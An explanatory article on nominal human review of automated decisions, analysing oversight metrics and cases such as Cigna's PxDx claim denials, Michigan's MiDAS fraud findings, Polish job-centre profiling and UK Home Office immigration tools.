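# Human-in-the-loop theatre: nominal human review of AI decisions in organisations

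## What a human reviewer of AI is for, and when the review is nominal

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, grant a loan or stop a benefit. Many of them also say that a person checks the result. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, change or reject what an automated system proposes before it takes effect. Human-in-the-loop theatre is one way this arrangement can fail. The person signs without judging the proposal, so the system's errors pass even though the file records a completed check.

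The phrase "human in the loop" is older than today's AI. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) traces it to supervisory control, the engineering study of people who run automated machinery. In that field's standard definition, operators give a computer instructions from time to time and receive information from it continuously, while the computer runs the process. They do not approve each action, such as the turn of a valve. The phrase now also covers people who must approve every decision, such as a loan officer who clicks "approve" on each application.

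### Approving each case and watching a running system

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two jobs a human reviewer can have by what happens if the person does nothing. They compare a person "in the loop" to a gate, because no output takes effect until that person acts. They compare a person "on the loop" to a switch, because that person can interrupt or redirect a process that otherwise continues. For example, a bank might hold each refusal letter until an officer clicks, or send the letters every night unless an officer watching a dashboard holds one back. Older scales of automation treat these as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux treat them as different kinds of role.

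Requiring a person to approve every case looks safer than having someone monitor the system. But each case has to wait for approval, so a slow reviewer costs the organisation money in a way that a slow monitor does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking is still fully in the loop in the causal sense, because no decision takes effect without that click, but a well-prepared monitor who approves nothing may protect people better.

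Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person whose approval the process requires is part of that process, and so is a poor overseer of it. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the evidence is both deciding the case and checking the score. Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to do both, and they propose adding a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer might watch for declining performance over many patients, and a compliance officer might order that the system be retrained.

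### What the reviewer is there to do

Rules that call for a human reviewer rarely state what the reviewer should achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises this omission and lists nine possible roles, several of which one person may fill at once.

The simplest purpose of a human reviewer is to catch errors, such as when the system mixes up two customers or misreads a payslip. A reviewer can also supply context when the output is sensible in general but wrong for the case at hand. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even though the software hasn't malfunctioned, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust it.

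A reviewer may also be there to protect the person the decision affects. One version of this idea holds that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the reviewer protects people by doing something for them, such as hearing their side or giving reasons they can contest. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses this point to criticise most writing on oversight, which concentrates on how well the official judges. An official could judge every case well and still leave the applicant unable to understand or question the result.

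A human reviewer can also take responsibility for a decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* notes that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, but this applies only if the person can prevent it. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise the reviewer is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the danger with the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged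 the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

Finally, a reviewer may be there to satisfy a rule. Some laws demand human involvement, and so do many company policies. Crootof and colleagues call this the "stand-in" role: the person serves as proof that somebody did something about the risk, whether or not any checking took place. They suspect that many humans in the loop now play this part, though they offer no count. (Their remaining roles include taking over when the system breaks down, slowing it, and preserving somebody's job.)

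A reviewer who signs without reading still serves the last two of these purposes, satisfying the rule and providing someone to blame. But that reviewer doesn't correct errors, supply missing context or consider the applicant's objections.

### Nominal review and the "theatre" label

A review is nominal when an organisation records it as done but it could not have changed the outcome, or did not change it because nobody judged the case. "Nominal review" is another name for human-in-the-loop theatre, and arguably a better one, because "theatre" suggests a deliberate show and often nobody is putting one on. For example, a manager who doubles the reviewers' daily quota may sincerely believe that the checks go on as before.

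This use of "theatre" comes from writing about security. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, used "security theater" to describe measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. One of his examples was the guard who looks at photo cards in an office lobby, although nobody has explained what a photo card proves. Another was the National Guard troops posted with unloaded guns at US airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Schneier says he coined the term in 2003, in a 2022 essay collected under *Entries Tagged "security theater"*.

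The idea had reached automated decisions by 2019, when Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser asked in *Strange Loops* what is at stake when a human only appears to be in the loop. They borrowed the design term "skeuomorph", which means a feature that survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter, and applied it to people. They describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who must turn away a driver for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one, and who has no power to make an exception. The driver sees a human face and supposes that a good argument might help. They call this a form of "design theater", but allow that it has honest uses, since most people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a doctor than from a machine. The clerk's presence becomes a problem when people take it to mean that the clerk has the power to decide.

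Green (2021) made the related argument that rules requiring human oversight give governments a false sense of security about flawed algorithms. By 2026, several labels for this worry were in use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warned of "procedural theater" in public agencies, and *Humanwashing* (2026) took its title from "greenwashing". The phrase "human-in-the-loop theater" itself appears in software vendors' glossaries, such as 1up's *Human-in-the-Loop Theater*, but it is unclear who first used it.

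A 2025 paper by John Kelsey and Schneier argues that some security measures survive because an organisation needs to show regulators, customers or a court that it did everything possible, even when little was possible. Keeping them is rational for whoever makes the decision. The same explanation applies well to human reviews of AI that check nothing. A weak check isn't necessarily theatre, though. Schneier argued in 2022 that easily forged vaccination cards were still worth checking, because most people did not cheat. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a third of a system's errors is providing a real check, though not a very good one.

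### Five conditions for a real review

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call nominal review "fictional human oversight", meaning that the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They say this capacity requires expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. The first four match the conditions that Crootof and colleagues set for holding a reviewer responsible. The fifth, protection, means that the reviewer must not suffer for disagreeing with the system. Neither list comes from an experiment, and the case for both is closer to common sense.

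A bank's system recommends refusing a loan to the owner of a bakery because her takings fell by half in the spring. A letter from her insurer, on the ninth page of her file, shows that a burst pipe had closed the shop for ten weeks, and the accounts after it show that takings have recovered. The loan officer reads all this, sees that the system treated the effect of a flood as a sign of a failing business, and grants the loan.

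Now change one thing at a time:

- Time: the officer has forty seconds per file and never reaches page nine.
- Information: she has all afternoon, but her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse".
- Competence: the whole file goes to a recruit who cannot read a small firm's accounts, and who has no idea whether the recovered takings would cover the repayments.
- Authority: the experienced officer is back, but she can only add a comment. The refusal goes out with a comment attached.
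- No penalty for disagreeing: she can reverse the decision, but each reversal counts against her monthly target and brings a meeting with her manager. After a few such meetings she lets the bakery go.

In all five versions the file reads the same: reviewed by a loan officer, loan refused.

Real workplaces seldom lose just one condition for effective review, and losing one can lead to losing another. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* reports accounts from people in New Zealand who review AI-written documents. A colleague with a text generator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which the expert who must approve it then needs hours to read and repair. Some experts admit that they sometimes "let it go". Others burn out and resign, and their replacements may be junior staff who trust the output more and sign faster, so a lack of time can lead to a lack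 of competence. These accounts come from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

### Three reviewers with the same record

Even with all five conditions in place, a reviewer may fail to review the system's decisions. Suppose three loan officers have each agreed with the system in 500 cases out of 500. The first cannot judge the cases because at least one of the conditions is missing. The second has the time, the file, the training and the power to judge them, but accepts each decision without assessing it. The third reads every file, reaches her own view, and agrees because the system was right every time. Only the first two officers' reviews are nominal.

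Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the good system with the ceremonial review, since both can produce approvals without changes. There are also two kinds of ceremonial review, which need different remedies. If the officer cannot judge, telling her to be more careful is useless, and the bank has to change her workload, her screen or her powers. If she could judge but does not, the problem is attention and habit. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the system does not flag, despite other available evidence. They use automation complacency for reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Both affect capable people, and research on pilots and drivers helps explain why. An officer who judges and agrees needs no remedy, and pushing her to disagree more often would only add mistakes.

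Baum and Laux observe that a watchful monitor who leaves an output alone has changed nothing about it, but would have stopped a defective one. The same is true of an attentive reviewer who signs off on a decision. An ordinary file shows only the signature, so an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewer is attentive or nominal has to look at how she treats the system's errors.

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system recommends. Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an officer overrides 30: 20 of the wrong ones and 10 that were right. Her override rate, the share of all reviewed cases that she overrides, is 3 per cent. Her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects or corrects, is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. An officer who overrode 30 cases at random would have the same override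 rate but would catch only one or two errors. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 10 out of 950, or about 1 per cent. It matters because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, human overseers can introduce errors of their own.

In daily work, however, nobody knows which 50 were wrong. An organisation can plant known wrong outputs in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the detection rate for these planted errors as a sign of whether oversight is real. The organisation can also have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping. It also gives the organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before the system could influence her.

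## Cigna's doctors and claim denials signed in batches

In March 2023, the US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, signed denials of patients' claims in batches without opening the files. Cigna disputes this account, and a lawsuit over it is still in progress. The reporters had seen internal spreadsheets showing how many denials each doctor signed, which can be used to work out how much time the doctors had for each one.

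### How PxDx worked

Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor, known as a medical director, to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. A nurse usually screens the claim first.

In the early 2010s Cigna adopted a quicker process for some cheap tests and treatments. It was PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". As former Cigna employees described it to ProPublica, it had four steps:

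1. Cigna drew up a list of procedures and, for each one, the diagnoses that justified it.
2. When a bill arrived after treatment, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis.
3. If the pair was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signed many denials at once with an electronic signature, without opening the patient's file.

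"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test for vitamin D deficiency in autumn 2021 because of persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Its letter bore a medical director's signature and said the test was not "medically necessary". The vague wording made him suspect that the director had not taken much care with his case. She denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

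PxDx was a list of rules that people wrote, not a model that learned from data. Cigna (2025), in its formal answer to the lawsuit, denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but it is a very simple one in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. The case still matters for AI because the doctor's role would look the same if a learned model had proposed the denials. If anything, batch signing is easier to defend for a rule list. A doctor can read the rule for vitamin D tests, agree with it, and know how the software will treat every claim it covers. Nobody can check a learned model that way, so its individual outputs need more review.

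HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes nH Predict, a predictive tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care that patient should need. In 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the estimate. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so even someone who had read the patient's file had a reason not to disagree with the estimate.

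### What fits into 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That amounts to about 100 hours of review. If the doctors had read just one file in a hundred for two minutes each, those 3,000 files would have taken all of that time.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court, Cigna called the 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gave no other figure. The conclusion does not depend on it, though. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Two months contain about 40 working days, and 40 eight-hour days come to 1,152,000 seconds. She therefore had less than 10 seconds per claim even if she did nothing else all day. (The count comes from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors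 told the reporters that its figures were total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.)

Ten seconds is too short to read a medical history, but Cigna describes a smaller task, in which the medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". A practised doctor might manage that in ten seconds when the policy is familiar. But the software has already compared the codes, and a doctor with little more information can catch a faulty match but cannot tell when a patient's history made the test reasonable. Extra time would not have helped much, because the doctors had so little to look at. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender.

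A better defence of batch signing is that if fifty claims all pair a vitamin D test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor arguably needs to think about that pair only once, so seconds per claim is the wrong measure. Cigna's lawyers come close to this argument when they say that medical directors could rely on coverage policies built on current research. The argument would justify the rule, but applying the rule would not amount to reviewing each patient's case. According to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would determine medical necessity.

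Review time is most useful for testing whether a review was possible. An organisation can divide a reviewer's working hours by the number of cases closed, then compare the result with the time it takes to read one file. If the reviewer had far less time than that, the review was nominal, even if the reviewer was skilled and well-meaning. Having enough time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

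### Why careful review did not pay

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. The tests and treatments on the PxDx list typically cost about the same. Cigna had been paying many small claims without question because a review cost more than the bill. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, led the team that built PxDx. The system made denials cheap, so Cigna could refuse claims it had once paid.

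In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can help detect nerve damage from diabetes, to PxDx. At the time, it paid for every such test without review. In an internal presentation, officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims individually would have cost about $3.6 million if each review cost $200, which is more than the denials would have saved. Cigna added the test, although officials acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience".

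Given these numbers, individual review was never a serious option for this test, so in practice Cigna could either pay every claim unseen or let a rule refuse some of them. Muney said that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors. Another former official, who helped conceive the program, recalled thinking it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's legal department approved it.

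Patients could still appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would. For the nerve test, that would mean about 890 appeals a year instead of 17,800 reviews. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, said it could make sense to an insurer to deny everything and see "which ones come back on appeal". The patient then has to find the error, usually without knowing that no doctor read the file.

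Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients'* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, worked more slowly on files that nurses had prepared, outside the PxDx batches. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial. She says her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that Cigna might fire her if she did not work faster. This is one former employee's account, but the newborn's file is a good example of an error that a doctor can catch by reading the file.

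### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the 2023 reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, because the software could automatically approve claims with the right codes. Howrigon did not accept this explanation, because Cigna had been paying the same claims before PxDx.

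Cigna Healthcare (2023) added that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It said that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, since providers in Cigna's network should not bill them. It also said that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1 per cent of its claims.

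In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group says the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, appeal, or discuss it with a medical director. The company says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It also says the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes use a similar process.

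Cigna is right that the denials were refusals to pay, not refusals to treat, and ProPublica had reported them that way. The 94 per cent payment rate is also compatible with the reporters' count of 300,000 denials. If those denials were the other 6 per cent, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months. But no doctor needed to review those payments, and the rate doesn't show how doctors handled the denials.

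Other parts of Cigna's reply are weaker. Its own 2014 presentation mentioned a "potential for increased out of pocket costs". According to ProPublica, the Medicare and Medicaid system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. In a May 2023 follow-up, ProPublica noted that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it had saved or passed on. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna funds five of their six plans. If so, it would have kept the savings on those plans.

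### How many of the denials were wrong

The public evidence does not show whether the denials were correct. A denial signed in one second can still be correct, and Muney maintained that PxDx simply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. The spreadsheet listed the number of denials but did not show how often the doctors overrode PxDx or what share of its errors they caught.

The 80 per cent figure that some accounts give for successful appeals against PxDx denials comes from a letter sent to Cigna in May 2023 by Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives. She noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. She suggested that PxDx might show a similar pattern and asked Cigna for the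 actual numbers. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* then gave the 80 per cent as though it described PxDx.

Even the true success rate for PxDx appeals would not show what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose Cigna denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win, a success rate of 80 per cent. If every appeal reached the right answer, 40 denials were wrong and 10 were right, but nobody has checked the other 950. The share of wrong denials among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4 to 99 per cent. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 50 are a poor guide to the rest.

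A successful appeal also does not always mean that the first decision was careless, because the treating doctor may have supplied a diagnosis code that was missing from the original bill. Appeals can go wrong too. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

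The "90 per cent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict has the same problem. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure comes from a lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The suit also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Estimating either system's real error rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of all its denials, with the full medical records.

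### The lawsuits

Cigna members sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it met its plans' requirement for a decision by a medical director because its doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes him as writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He therefore allowed part of the case to proceed, including some plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

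A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally takes the allegations as true and asks whether they would support a claim, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) explains. The ruling therefore did not establish that Cigna did what the plaintiffs allege. Drozd did weigh evidence on one point, and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He also dismissed the demand for the unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is about how Cigna reviewed claims, and the plaintiffs could win it without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

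In its answer that May, Cigna admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, including some billed for two of the plaintiffs. It denied breaking the law.

A second proposed class action, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, has been under way in Connecticut since November 2023 and makes similar allegations. The two cases share much of their evidence, and Cigna's witnesses testify once for both. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the California case, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The timetable proposed in August gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose that request and the plaintiffs until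 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

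## Caseworkers in Michigan, Poland and Britain

Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files. Public agency staff who work with automated systems can often look at a person's record, and officially they can reject the computer's conclusion. Even so, Michigan's investigators let through thousands of fraud findings that the state later withdrew, and Polish job-centre clerks almost never changed the result of a system that many of their offices thought useless. In Britain, a dispute continues over software that recommends people for immigration enforcement. Working conditions seem to explain much of this, particularly how much trouble it is for staff to disagree with the system.

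### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit. In many cases the program both identified the fraud and imposed the penalty. In others it flagged suspected fraud and an investigator took over.

The state later reviewed these findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases where the agency had penalised someone who did not appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those findings. The other 22,589 had also gone to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of them. It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

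The main source of error in the cases with staff involvement was that the agency took wage figures for a whole quarter and averaged them over its 13 weeks. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other eight. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have worked in every week she claimed for, and the agency treats her truthful report of no earnings in those weeks as a lie.

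Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in an interim count of 14,454 staff-handled cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement did not prevent these errors, because an investigator who divides $6,500 in earnings by 13 weeks gets the same weekly figure as the computer, however careful she is. To find the actual weekly earnings, she needed a breakdown from the employer, which the agency itself often struggled to get during its review. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

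A reversal does not prove the person innocent. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some of these people may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. In August 2017 the agency also said that in most reversals people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In May it had given averaging as the main reason, but the May count covers only part of the staff-handled cases, which may explain the difference. Wage records do not show whether someone meant to deceive, so intent is the sort of question that needs a human reviewer.

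### Why 85 and 44 per cent do not measure the investigators' work

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random or explain how it chose which cases they received, so the two figures don't show that investigators halved the error rate. The investigators' cases may have been harder than the rest, if the program sent them the doubtful ones, or easier, if it sent them the strongest leads.

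The bigger problem is that the review covered only people who were penalised, so it left out the cases investigators cleared. Suppose the program referred 200 cases, of which 170 were wrong, and investigators threw out 146 of the wrong ones. Of the 54 penalties left, 24 (44 per cent) would be wrong, and the investigators would have an excellent catch rate of 86 per cent. Suppose instead that the program referred 100 cases, of which 44 were wrong, and investigators approved them all. Again 44 per cent of penalties would be wrong, but the catch rate would be zero.

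Some of the reversals also rested on facts the investigators never had. In 15 per cent of the reversals in the interim count, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, it used information that had arrived after the original decision. The review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

Roughly 9,900 fraud findings were overturned on review even though they had gone to an investigator, so referral to a person was not enough of a safeguard. The word "investigator" may also overstate that person's role, since in May the agency described the same group of cases as having "some level of staff involvement".

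The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and said that only trained staff have made them since. This puts a person in every case, but it would not have helped the roofer if the staff had kept averaging. So many reversals came from averaging that the federal decision to disallow it probably improved accuracy more than the extra human step did.

### Polish clerks who almost never changed the result

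In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, software calculated the profile from 24 pieces of data. Eight came from registration, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to an option on a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 options.

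About two thirds of people were assigned to the second profile, which got most of the resources. Around 30 per cent were assigned to the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. They had no legal right to challenge the computer's result or demand human review, so the clerk was their main protection against a wrong profile.

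The clerk could accept or refuse each profile, and early statistics suggest that clerks refused just under 1 in 100. This was mostly because they lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision.

A low override rate proves little by itself, because the profiles might have been right. But in a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These figures at most suggest that clerks disagreed with the profiles, since a clerk can think a label correct and still find it useless. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) provides better evidence. Using interviews, documents and statistics, it found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they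 were critical of it.

They also found that clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. The interview was one place where this could happen. A clerk who thinks that a client belongs in the second profile may be able to pick the listed answer that leads there. (After a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, got the scoring rules published, some unemployed people did much the same for themselves.)

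The 1 in 100 figure counts only open refusals, so these workarounds mean it understates how much the clerks influenced the results. But secretly adjusting an answer is a poor substitute for an override. The record then shows the clerk agreeing with the computer, and the ministry loses the evidence of a possible scoring problem that an open refusal would have provided. The adjustment also helps only those clients whose clerk is willing to make it.

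Practice varied a good deal between offices. In many areas, the computer's profile effectively determined the decision. In others, staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted the decision to what the unemployed person hoped for. All the offices used the same software under the same law, so deference should have been more uniform if it came only from the way people respond to computers. Differences in local job markets may explain some of the variation, but the comparison suggests that the way each office was run also mattered.

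Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) sorts the influences on Polish clerks' oversight into four types, related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On policy, the ministry described the profile as advice but also wanted uniform decisions across the country, so a clerk who overrode it was doing her job but also undermining that uniformity. Time pressure and nervous supervisors are organisational influences, and the fixed list of answers is a technological one. Professionalism presumably includes how far clerks see assessing clients as their own expertise. Telling clerks to be more alert to the computer's mistakes would not change most of these influences.

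In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that an act of parliament should have set out which data the profiling could use, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The clerks' reviews did not lead to this decision.

### IPIC and the effort of rejecting

The UK Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). Like Cigna's PxDx, it applies rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. It recommends people for steps such as preparation for removal from the country, detention when they next report to the authorities, or referral to another public body that might stop their benefits. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

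Most of what the public knows about this comes from training guides that the campaign group Privacy International obtained, heavily redacted, under freedom of information law. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) sets out what caseworkers have to do in each case. The differences are small, but they add up:

| | If the caseworker accepts | If the caseworker rejects |
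|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | A choice from a menu, usually with optional free text |
| Time to change the decision, in several sets of rules | 5 days | 20 days |
| Further work | Enter the action in the casework system | Update other records so that the tool does not recommend the person again |

Privacy International calls the first two rows "design nudges" towards accepting. The Home Office asks for reasons to find faults in the rules or the data, which is sensible. But a wrong recommendation that a caseworker accepts is also a sign of a fault, and arguably a more urgent one, because it goes ahead. Since caseworkers give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, the Home Office learns most about the errors they have already caught.

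The time limits are harder to interpret. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation may do serious harm, and she has a quarter of the time to undo it. Perhaps the limit is shorter because somebody is waiting to act on accepted cases. The third row also weakens the complaint a little, because rejecting may not always take longer. Staff who accept someone for digital reporting, for example, must then set that person up on the system themselves.

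In the rules for sharing cases with other public bodies, the guide tells managers to inform the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". It is unclear how many is too many. A run of rejections is a good reason to check whether a rule is faulty, but a caseworker who hears about the instruction could easily take it as a warning against rejecting cases. Those managers also have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases, which is a real safeguard if they do it properly.

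It is uncertain whether any of this changes what caseworkers decide. An internal evaluation of an IPIC pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. The rate could have risen because users scrutinised the recommendations less or because the recommendations improved. The evaluation also noted that users picked the catch-all reason, "not listed", disproportionately often. They may have wanted the quickest way through the menu, or the menu may have lacked their actual reasons.

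The guides tell caseworkers to check the Home Office's databases and accept a recommendation if it is appropriate. To detain someone lawfully, an official has to weigh how long removal will take, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities, but the guides do not explain how.

### A tagging tool that could not recommend removing the tag

Privacy International's complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office introduced in November 2022. Caseworkers used it in quarterly reviews of foreign offenders wearing GPS tags on immigration bail. They entered details such as offences, health problems and missed appointments, and the tool calculated a "harm score", which set a minimum period on the ankle tag. It then recommended either keeping the ankle tag (red) or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner (green).

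Neither result was to end the monitoring, although caseworkers were supposed to consider that too, and none of the standard review forms provided for it. In twelve weeks of 2023 the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 per cent of them, or about 16. Privacy International takes this as evidence of poor review. Poor review may be part of the reason, but the law requires the Home Office to monitor these people unless this is impractical or would breach their human rights, so even careful reviewers might have ended monitoring in few cases.

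The approval process made it easier to keep someone on the ankle tag than to move them to the less strict handheld device, whichever colour the computer had produced. A caseworker who wanted to move someone to the device needed approval from an authorising officer, who could send the case back. If the reason was the person's health, the tool also prompted for confirmation that a fairly senior official had made the request. A caseworker who kept someone on the tag got feedback afterwards but apparently didn't need approval first.

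The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International doubts this and points to a May 2024 Home Office letter that mentions a support tool in one man's review. But the date of that review is blacked out, so it could have taken place before August 2023.

### The Home Office's answer and the regulator's response

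Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025 with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It argued, among other things, that human review of both tools' outputs may not amount to the meaningful involvement the law requires. It asked the ICO to make the Home Office stop using the tools in immigration enforcement, or at least bring them into line with the law.

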